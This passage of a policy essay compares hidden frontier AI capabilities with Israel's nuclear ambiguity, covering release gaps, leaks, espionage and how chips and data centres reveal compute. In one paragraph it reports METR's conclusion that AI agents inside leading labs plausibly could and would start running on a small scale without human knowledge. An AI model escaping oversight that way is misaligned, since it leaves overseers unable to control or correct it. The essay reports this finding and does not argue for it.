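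METR published its own findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. But METR had kept the right to state its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions. METR wrote in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. A rival can learn from these disclosures that Anthropic has methods worth hiding, but not what those methods are. Israel, by contrast, has never let an outside body describe the outline of what it keeps secret.

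### Claude Mythos and its readers

A company can also reveal a model by announcing that it won't sell it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Decoder doubted that the model was "too dangerous" to release and called the claim a publicity tactic that OpenAI had used years earlier with GPT-2. Zhipu's later results suggest that the danger was real, since an American developer used Mythos as the standard for judging them.

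In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI risks in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Chen didn't allege that anyone had used either model against China.

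Chen's article shows that a restricted model can impress a foreign government. It is weaker evidence of how Chinese intelligence assesses such models, because the minister was writing for the public and may have had political reasons to name American products. He may also have had secret information, but he could have written the article without it, because the American companies had advertised their models.

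He did not discuss China's own use of AI in cyberattacks. Beijing routinely denies carrying out such attacks, although Western researchers have attributed many to it. China is thus already silent about one use of its models, even though it is open about many of them.

### Measuring the release gap

Products, like test results, establish only a minimum for what a company can do. How much more it can do depends on the release gap, which outsiders can estimate only when they learn of an unreleased model.

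| Model | Existed by | Public release | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics-contest model | Summer 2025 | Still months away in August 2025 | Several months |
| Anthropic's "Metis" | February 2026 | None by 19 August 2026 | 6 months and growing |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | June 2026, if Claude Fable 5 was as strong | 2 months |
| OpenAI's fluid-flow model | September 2026 | November 2026, if it became GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 months |

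These figures vary in reliability. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) recounts that OpenAI openly described the first model but held it back, despite its gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The figure for Metis comes from remarks by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, relayed by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*. The last figure relies on gw's guess that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model that shared its pretraining, produced the fluid-flow result. For Mythos and the fluid-flow model, the time is counted from when the public heard of the model, which may have been long after the company began using it.

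Four cases don't show a clear change in the length of the delay before release. AI Frontiers wrote in August 2025 that leading models spent months in internal use before release, and this still seemed true in late 2026. But the difference in capability between internal and released models has probably grown, because models now improve faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

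If models improve by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a three-month delay hides 3.5 points. At twice that rate it hides 7 points, as much as a six-month delay at the original rate. Across the range of METR's estimate, a three-month delay would hide about 4.5 to 10.5 points.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of these people wanted to slow development, which may have given them reason to stress the danger. But the models' work supports their account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

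Other evidence points to a smaller gap, at least for some models. METR's November assessment included a graph that showed Anthropic models without naming them. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another forum user, dprkay (2026), noticed that two of the unreleased models shared dates with public ones and differed from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. The graph's recent trend is 29 points a year, so this difference equals about three weeks of progress. dprkay assumed that the models in each pair were versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the comparison reveals little about the models that Anthropic pretrained later.

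Outsiders sometimes get direct access to unreleased models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June 2026. METR publicly concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. A foreign government that read this learned something about all four companies' unreleased models without testing any of them.

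The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to widen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that releasing a model takes a lot of work that does not help a company's own research. Staff have to build filters and interfaces, deal with lawyers, and train the model for tasks such as designing slides. A company racing to automate AI research would rather spend that effort on the next model, and it might also fear a public backlash if each release threatened more jobs.

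To prevent this, Patel proposes that no company be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use that model for 90 days. Some employees think the best models are already too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use in building the next one. The rule would force companies to reveal the models that matter most to their research, but it would do little to expose a secret government project unless the government also agreed to follow it.

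### What withholding costs

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what a company loses by holding back its best model. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the second. That implies an increase of about $5.2 billion, from about $11.6 billion. He attributes the slower growth partly to a period in which Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's.

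Suppose a company of this size withheld its best model for a quarter and kept selling the old one. It would lose about $2.6 billion in revenue if that halved its growth, and $5.2 billion if growth stopped. The loss could continue afterwards, because businesses build their own software around a model and customers who have moved to a competitor may not return. A company that stopped selling AI entirely would lose $16.8 billion a quarter, or $67 billion a year, though it could offset part of that by using the chips that serve customers for research instead.

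Withholding a model also has benefits. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming product Codex, wrote that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as adding that Astra had raised productivity so much that OpenAI brought some of its plans forward by six months. If a hidden model speeds up research that much, withholding it may be worth a few billion dollars in lost sales.

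But a company can't make that bargain for long without someone to finance it. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would cover only about a sixth of its computing commitments. It needs customers or investors for the rest, and investors will want evidence that the models are good. A wealthy state could use taxes to replace the lost revenue, but it would then be paying tens of billions of dollars a year to keep its AI capability ambiguous, on top of the cost of the AI. Israel gave up no sales by keeping quiet about its bombs.

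A state also loses influence abroad when its companies stop selling. This influence has no market price, but China's leading developers, with state support, accept heavy losses to win foreign users. If they withdrew their models, many of those users would switch to American ones. A government that hid its best AI might protect a military advantage but lose some of the foreign dependence its companies had spent years building.

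### Moves towards closure in China

The Chinese government seems to feel both pressures. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, a possibility the House Homeland Security Committee also mentions. Some Chinese developers have tightened their licences to make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements. In mid-November Alibaba, which had built a wide following with its open Qwen models, launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights.

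Official statements and company releases still point towards openness. Zhipu published the weights of its powerful hacking model after the reported talks. In his September article, Chen criticised "closed-source ecosystems" and called AI an "international public good". China's government could hardly defend that position if it cut off foreign users altogether, but it could let companies publish good models and keep the best ones in China.

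Commercial motives may explain much of the tightening. A developer that has attracted users with free models will eventually want them to pay, and charging is easier when they have to use its servers. Alibaba advertises Qwen4-Max as a rival to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and customers can test that claim. Keeping the weights private makes a model harder to copy and to study closely, but a government that wanted to keep the model's capability ambiguous would have to stop the company from selling it.

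## What researchers and officials carry with them

A government can stop a company from selling its best model, but the people who built the model will still know what it can do. Israel and South Africa had few people building their nuclear weapons and could watch them closely. Frontier AI companies employ thousands of people, many of whom could work for a competitor next month.

### Two closed workforces

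Mordechai Vanunu said that Dimona employed about 2,700 people in the mid-1980s, of whom only about 150 could enter Machon 2, the underground plant that separated plutonium and made parts for bombs. South Africa's entire programme involved about 400 people at any one time, and De Klerk told parliament that the government had restricted knowledge of it to ministers who needed to know.

These workers had almost nowhere else to use their skills. No other Israeli employer needed people who could shape plutonium, so a technician who wanted to do the same work elsewhere would have had to approach a foreign government. Engineers in both countries kept their weapons work out of scientific journals. Still, some foreigners knew part of Israel's secret, because French companies had helped build Dimona, including the underground plant.

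### Mordechai Vanunu

Vanunu started work at Dimona in 1977. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Vanunu Affair*, he took 57 photographs inside the plant before losing his job in 1985 and moving to Australia. He then offered his story to the Sunday Times in London, which had nuclear scientists question him.

The Sunday Times took so long to check Vanunu's story that he also approached a rival paper, the Sunday Mirror. Amnesty International UK repeats an allegation that the Mirror's owner, Robert Maxwell, told Israel's intelligence service that Vanunu was in London. An Israeli agent calling herself Cindy lured him to Rome, where on 30 September 1986 he was kidnapped, drugged and put on a ship to Israel. The Sunday Times published his story five days later.

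The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986) described a factory under the Negev desert that had been making warheads for 20 years and had almost certainly begun to make thermonuclear weapons. Vanunu's figures implied that it produced about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs at 4 kilograms each, or 200 over two decades. The newspaper estimated the arsenal at between 100 and 200 bombs.

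Most outsiders had imagined a much smaller arsenal. A CIA official had spoken in 1976 of 10 to 20 weapons, and Segula's *October 5 1986* describes the new figure as ten times the previous estimates. MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) quotes Theodore Taylor, an American nuclear scientist, as saying there "should no longer be any doubt" about Israel's weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *Mordechai Vanunu, Israel and the Bomb* (2004) notes that foreign experts also learned a good deal from the photographs about how advanced those weapons were.

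Vanunu's account may have led to an overestimate of Israel's arsenal. He had seen the production line but not the stockpile, so the estimate depended on assuming that the plant had always run at the rate he described. In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' researchers still put the arsenal at 90 warheads, below the low end of the Sunday Times's range.

Israeli officials refused to comment on the day the story appeared, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Sunday, October 5, 1986*. A court tried Vanunu behind closed doors, convicted him of treason and espionage and sentenced him to 18 years. The prosecution came close to confirming his story. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity* observes that the speed with which Israel brought him home for trial showed how seriously it took his claims. But the secret trial let the government punish him without saying publicly which of those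 claims were true.

The silence also lasted because his disclosure mattered little to other governments, which already thought that Israel could destroy a city. MERIP cites a poll in which only 4 per cent of respondents believed that Israel had no nuclear weapons. Learning that it had 150 bombs instead of 15 gave its neighbours little reason to behave differently, and no explosion forced them to react. A similar leak about AI would do more damage, because even a modest correction to rivals' estimate of a hidden model's lead might change what they did.

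### What Soviet spies learned

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs, was much larger than Dimona. Its designers worked at an isolated laboratory in New Mexico, but the Soviet Union still learned their methods. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the design of the plutonium bomb. The Soviets received that design from two separate spies and copied it for their first test in 1949.

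The second copy was valuable because Soviet leaders feared that the FBI had planted the first, and the scientists had reason to believe they would be executed if the test failed. The design also helped with a shortage of good uranium ore, most of which the Western allies had bought. The Soviets would have struggled to enrich enough of what remained for a gun-type bomb, but their poorer ore was adequate for making plutonium.

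The two most important spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, were physicists whom the project needed. Fuchs was a German communist who had fled the Nazis. Hall, who offered his services at 19, said the Soviet Union should not have to face "blackmail" at a peace conference. Neither began spying for money. According to the study, their help probably sped up the Soviet bomb, though the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years without them.

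Espionage of this kind doesn't necessarily end official silence. When President Harry Truman told Joseph Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had an unusually destructive new weapon, Stalin showed little surprise and didn't reveal that he already knew about it. Intelligence services usually want to protect their sources, so a government may know a rival's secret for years without announcing it. Vanunu posed a different danger to Israel because he wanted to make its secret public.

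### How many people could reveal an AI secret

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates how many people governments would have to watch if they banned such research. The estimates range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure, and notes that few people have the skills to advance the frontier.

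The nuclear record gives a very rough idea of how long such a group might keep quiet. Machon 2 produced one Vanunu in about 20 years with 150 workers, or one in 3,000 person-years. South Africa's 400 people worked for some 17 years without a comparable public disclosure, which lowers the combined rate to about one in 10,000. If *N* people each have that chance of going public in any year, the chance that nobody does so for *T* years is about

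*e*^(−*NT*/10,000)

At that rate, a secret AI project with 2,000 staff would have an 82 per cent chance of staying secret for one year and a 37 per cent chance of staying secret for five. With 10,000 staff, the chance would be 37 per cent for even one year. The rate is based on a single man, so it is little better than a guess, but it is probably too low for AI because AI researchers change jobs more easily than Dimona's technicians could.

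SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80 per cent of its recruits for at least two years and OpenAI 67 per cent. If people leave at a steady rate, about 11 per cent of Anthropic's recruits and 18 per cent of OpenAI's left each year. Many go to direct competitors. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, joined Anthropic in August 2024 and left for another start-up about six months later.

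Some researchers also move to companies in other countries. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, moved to the Chinese company ByteDance in 2025 to lead its basic AI research. Such moves are possible partly because the American workforce is international. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the share who had earned it in the United States.

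The United States would therefore lose many of its best people if it staffed a closed laboratory only with its own citizens. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by suspending the models for all its customers.

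Engineers who use a hidden model in their daily work soon learn what it can do, even if the government tells only a few people how good it is.

### What fits in a person's head

No one can memorise a model's weights, because a trillion of them, stored at one byte each, fill a terabyte. A thief has to copy the files, which leaves traces that an employer may notice. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, Feith cites the case of Leon Ding, a Google engineer who was quietly setting up his own company in China. Ding took more than 2,000 pages of internal Google material on AI, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

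A researcher who takes no files still remembers which ideas worked and which failed. Knowing that a method succeeds at full scale could save a competitor months of expensive trials. Some ideas also take little computing power to test. Scher cites a study which found that around half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed the computing capacity of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. But many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so a departing employee's memory of the large experiments may be worth more than the idea itself.

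*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* makes a similar distinction. If progress depends on simple new ideas, a spy can pass on a great deal in a few pages. If it depends mainly on building larger models with known techniques, stolen ideas matter less, although spies could still report how a developer prepares its data or assembles its computers. Research taste, the judgement of which problems are worth attempting, is harder to steal, but a company can hire the person who has it.

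A model's capability is the easiest fact for researchers and officials to reveal, and the one a state would most want to keep ambiguous. A short sentence such as "Our internal model scores 190" is enough. It would not help a rival government build the model, but that government would learn how far behind it was.

People who leave over safety have mostly disclosed much less than this. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that spring and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose his shares for it. Both criticised their employer without revealing its methods. Such departures still show how little a company can rely on the habit of silence that protects Israel's bomb.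 The more than two dozen sources who described the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 disclosed more than Leike or Kokotajlo did.

### Foreign interest in the laboratories

American officials and former officials say that China is trying to reach these people. In his testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, Feith contrasted Los Alamos with today's laboratories, whose employees travel, change jobs, publish research and work with outside contractors. At another hearing of the committee, on 21 July, Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). In June, David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told another House committee that companies, professors and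 researchers were "all fair targets" (IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets*, 2026).

Much of this testimony is about China's incentives, and the witnesses wanted Congress to spend more on counterintelligence. The Ding conviction is firmer evidence, though it concerns one man with commercial motives. Gladstone AI, a private firm that interviewed laboratory staff and intelligence officers, went further and judged that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory (The Washington Times, 2025). If Gladstone is right, Beijing may already know more about the American release gap than the American public does.

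American intelligence officers have the same interest in foreign laboratories. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) urges the agency's officers to recruit sources who know about AI and to ask them about, among other things, the performance of frontier models. Mulligan, a former case officer, expects many potential sources to feel conflicted about their work. He suggests that those who fear AI could destroy humanity may care little about which country wins, and would respond better to the argument that only the United States can develop it carefully.

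Mulligan also warns that AI makes it easier for a source to invent convincing reports and documents. This could help a state that wants to keep its capabilities ambiguous. A foreign intelligence service that hears of an extraordinary hidden model will want a second source, as the Soviets did with the bomb design, and may remain unsure for some time.

### Senator Warner's remark

Officials outside the laboratories also learn what hidden models can do, and they may have good reasons to talk about it. On 11 June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on AI. The committee's notice, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists it as an open session, broadcast live, with Feith among the four witnesses. Senator Mark Warner, who is also vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued there that the government should be required to test powerful models before their release. He said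 that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

American agencies had been using Mythos to test their own systems, but Warner's words spread online as news that it had hacked the NSA. An unnamed official then told the press that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, cautioned against taking him literally because the result surely depended on other tools and particular conditions. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

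The official's correction made Warner's claim less alarming, but it also confirmed that the tests had taken place and had found real weaknesses. Foreign governments still couldn't tell how many systems Mythos could have entered without help from inside, but they learned that a senator with access to secret briefings took the danger seriously, and that the head of the NSA apparently did too.

An official like Warner, who had authority but offered no documents, may be a harder problem for a government trying to stay ambiguous than Vanunu, who had photographs but no authority. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in a hearing, so the administration could not have prosecuted Warner as Israel prosecuted Vanunu. It also could not easily have disowned him, because he was trying to change the law and needed the public to understand why. American legislators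 can hardly regulate AI without saying what it can do, whereas Israeli politicians rarely have to discuss nuclear weapons to pass a law.

### China's controls on travel

China has restricted the people who work on AI more than the United States has. Since early 2026 it has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chipmaking now also need Beijing's permission for even a short trip abroad, and that officials plan to extend the rule to more people. Officials had grown more worried after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later made Meta undo.

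Separate rules, in force since 15 September, apply to Chinese citizens generally. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that officials can bar people from leaving if they break technology import and export regulations or endanger "industrial or technological security". Someone who engages in illegal activities abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after returning. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the agency that China can define such offences vaguely, so only future cases will show outsiders how far the rules reach.

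These controls can prevent a leading engineer from taking a job in California, and they make it harder for a foreign case officer to meet one at a conference. The rule on families makes defection more painful, since an engineer on an approved trip may have to leave a spouse and children behind. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to detect a covert AI project and suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but that offer would help much less if the family can't leave the country.

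China's travel limits don't stop engineers from moving between Chinese companies, or people in China from sending messages or publishing papers. China also can't take back what its researchers abroad already know. Travel limits don't prevent careless handling of data either. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek, while distilling Claude, sent it their own users' conversations, some containing confidential business information.

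Restrictions can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. If a well-known Chinese engineer suddenly stops attending foreign conferences, American analysts can draw a similar conclusion, though they will learn more about the engineer's importance than about what the engineer has built.

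The main harm from limits on travel is the loss of talent. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving for good. Someone who would once have come home after studying in the United States may now stay abroad. The limits also cut researchers off from foreign colleagues, which matters less to a country that is far ahead than to one that is trying to catch up.

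### Two secrets that experts did keep

Two cases from cryptography show that mobile experts can still keep an important technical secret.

In 1970 James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed that two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt the message. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a related method soon afterwards. In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, and a team at MIT published a method close to Cocks's the following year. GCHQ acknowledged its earlier work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

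So only GCHQ had the idea for about six years, and only GCHQ had Cocks's method for about four. For the next twenty years it concealed only that it had been first, which was much easier because everyone could already use the technique and few people had reason to ask who had discovered it first.

The second secret lasted longer and involved a private company, IBM. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which American banks and government offices used for decades. By 1974 the designers had discovered an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies the differences between the results. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, they reveal parts of the key. IBM's team arranged the cipher's internal tables to resist the attack. The NSA,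 which already knew of the technique, asked IBM to keep it secret.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis and published it in 1990. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well and that small changes to the cipher's tables made it much weaker, which suggested that the designers had known about the method. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team that designed DES, confirmed this in 1994 and explained that publishing the design criteria would have revealed a powerful technique and reduced the American advantage in cryptography. The evidence had been in a public standard since 1977, but hardly anyone had known what to look for.

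In both cases few people knew the secret, and they worked for institutions that expected discretion. Neither GCHQ nor IBM had to publicize its discovery to benefit from it. DES, for example, protected its users whether or not they knew why it was strong. There were very few academic cryptographers in the early 1970s, so outsiders took years to find the same ideas. Each secret lost its technical value when outsiders discovered it independently, since no employee had leaked it.

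A state could probably keep a narrow AI discovery, such as a training method, secret within a small team for a while, as GCHQ and IBM did with their discoveries, if it could benefit without having to impress anyone. But those secret discoveries deterred no one. A state that wanted opacity would have to convince its rivals that it had the model, which means letting some evidence out and then stopping the people who know more from adding to it.

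Outside discovery is also likely to come much sooner in AI, since thousands of researchers at competing laboratories are working on the same problems. OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis ten days after Anthropic's. A state can't prevent such discoveries by keeping its own researchers loyal. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps eventually all of it, and a state might then need to trust only a few dozen people with its best methods. But its rivals would be automating their research too, and could find the same methods without recruiting any of those people.

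## What chips, power and buildings reveal

Loyal staff can keep a project's results secret, but outsiders can see its buildings. American officials discovered the Dimona reactor while Israel was still building it, and newspapers reported it in December 1960. Even so, Israel has refused for decades to acknowledge what the site produces.

### The discovery of Dimona

In late July 1960 an employee of an American company that had installed a small research reactor in Israel told US diplomats about a second, much larger one. An Israeli oil executive had told him that French engineers were building it near Beersheba. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) reconstructs what followed. American and British military attachés photographed the site, where the reactor's dome was plainly visible. Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan,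 visited Israel that autumn and noticed that it was training far more specialists than its declared projects needed. Someone at the Weizmann Institute also mentioned, to the distress of Gomberg's guide, that one laboratory there expected to work with grams of plutonium.

On 8 December, American intelligence agencies concluded that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of the complex. Secretary of State Christian Herter showed the Israeli ambassador photographs the next day, and a week later the French foreign minister admitted that France had helped. The story reached the press, partly through leaks by John McCone, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission. On 21 December, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told the Knesset that the reactor was "exclusively for peaceful purposes".

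The Americans had been slow to recognize the project, since Israel had begun digging at least two years earlier and Washington already had several clues. In June 1959 Norway had told an American official that it was selling Israel heavy water, which this type of reactor needs, but the memorandum recording this went astray. Cohen and Burr think that earlier pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project. By December 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower had only weeks left in office, and his administration chose not to challenge Ben-Gurion's account.

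Ben-Gurion could no longer deny that the reactor existed, so he claimed it had a peaceful purpose. Photographs couldn't disprove this, because a reactor doesn't produce usable plutonium by itself; a second plant has to separate the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel. At a White House meeting on 19 December 1960, Eisenhower's science adviser was unsure whether Dimona had such a plant, while McCone's staff believed it did. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) shows that analysts correctly reported that month that the complex would include one. Until the late 1960s, every later American assessment now known treated the question as unsettled. The plant was underground, so the attachés' 1960 photographs couldn't show it, and American visitors in the following years never found it.

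### From a reactor's heat to a number of bombs

Analysts can still learn a great deal from a reactor's size. When uranium atoms split, they release heat and neutrons, and some of the neutrons turn other uranium atoms into plutonium, so a reactor that produces more heat also makes more plutonium. A reactor like Dimona's makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it sustains for a day.

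Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, modelled the reactor from declassified American reports and Vanunu's testimony. Its specified power was 26 megawatts, but its director told American visitors in 1961 that it had three cooling circuits of 13 megawatts each, enough for 39. If it ran at that power for 270 days a year, its annual output in grams was

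39 × 270 × 0.98 ≈ 10,300

That is about 10 kilograms, enough for two bombs at 5 kilograms each. In January 1963, before the reactor was operating, American intelligence estimated that it could supply one or two weapons a year (National Security Archive, 2019).

The method fails if the analyst gets the reactor's power wrong. In 1960 Israel's ambassador said it was 24 megawatts, while Gomberg guessed 250. An assumption like Gomberg's may explain why Herter told John F. Kennedy in January 1961 that Dimona could make 90 kilograms of plutonium by 1963, enough for 10 to 15 weapons. The National Security Archive also records this remark. By Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin's figures, the reactor started up around 1964 and didn't reach 90 kilograms until about the end of 1971.

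The Dimona reactor's later output is less certain. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think Israel raised the power in stages to about 86 megawatts and doubled plutonium production to 20 kilograms a year. However, satellite images from 1971 and 2021 show the same cooling towers, so nobody can confirm the increase from outside. Vanunu's testimony about the flow of liquid through the separation plant implies about 21 kilograms a year, but the number of plutonium pieces he saw each week implies 40, the figure the Sunday Times published. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin prefer the lower figure, and suggest that the plant may also have been recasting plutonium from older bombs without Vanunu's knowledge.

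By one estimate, Dimona had made about 830 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 2020, give or take 100. That would be enough for 150 to 190 warheads, roughly twice the usual estimate of about 90. Israel may have run the reactor for decades mainly to make tritium, a gas that increases a bomb's power and decays by about 5.5 per cent a year. The physical evidence therefore gives a ceiling on the size of the arsenal, and a fairly firm one, because no new idea in bomb design would let the same reactor make ten times as much plutonium.

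### Counting chips and finding data centres

Computing capacity is AI's nearest equivalent to a reactor's power. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) that would provide the same capacity. Scher observes that chips and data centres are the only ingredients of AI research with a notable physical footprint.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a July study of how governments might enforce limits on AI, compiles the available estimates of how much of this capacity outsiders can find. Researchers at Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could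 trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

Tracing chips is feasible because the industry is concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and three make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But owners often rent out their chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. A trace may therefore end at a cloud company without revealing whose model runs there.

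Outsiders know less about where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had located facilities holding 15 per cent of them, though it had looked only for large sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers start from news reports and satellite images, then use building permits and company documents to estimate a site's power and computing capacity. They have since widened the search, and by September 2026 had covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since one counts chips and the other weights them by speed. Governments can also buy this kind of information. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells a data-centre model based partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center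 Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that analysts can mostly detect facilities that nobody is trying to hide if they hold at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. The main clue is cooling equipment that is unusually large for the size of the building. An earlier estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for an intelligence agency to examine one by one, but it probably missed many Chinese facilities.

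Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold comes from a single analysis of satellite images. The software in that analysis recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

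*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence. Most of its stronger methods require a government to accept monitoring, and a government that wanted to keep its AI capability ambiguous would probably refuse.

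A site at the detection threshold would perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. At that rate, it could complete the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, in about two months, based on outside estimates that the training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest sites are far bigger, and Epoch found that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

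### Why capacity is a loose guide to capability

An analyst who has correctly counted a country's chips still can't judge its best model without knowing how developers use the chips and how good their methods are.

Developers divide their chips between research, training and serving customers, and they can move chips from one task to another. The building looks much the same from outside however the chips are used. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the capacity that five leading developers use for all these purposes (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Those developers sell products and talk to investors, which gives researchers much more evidence than a defence ministry would provide.

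Better methods also reduce the computing power that a given capability requires. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of about three each year. Progress may well be faster now that AI does much of the research. Even at the older rate, a developer whose methods are a year ahead can do with 10,000 chips what would take other developers about 30,000.

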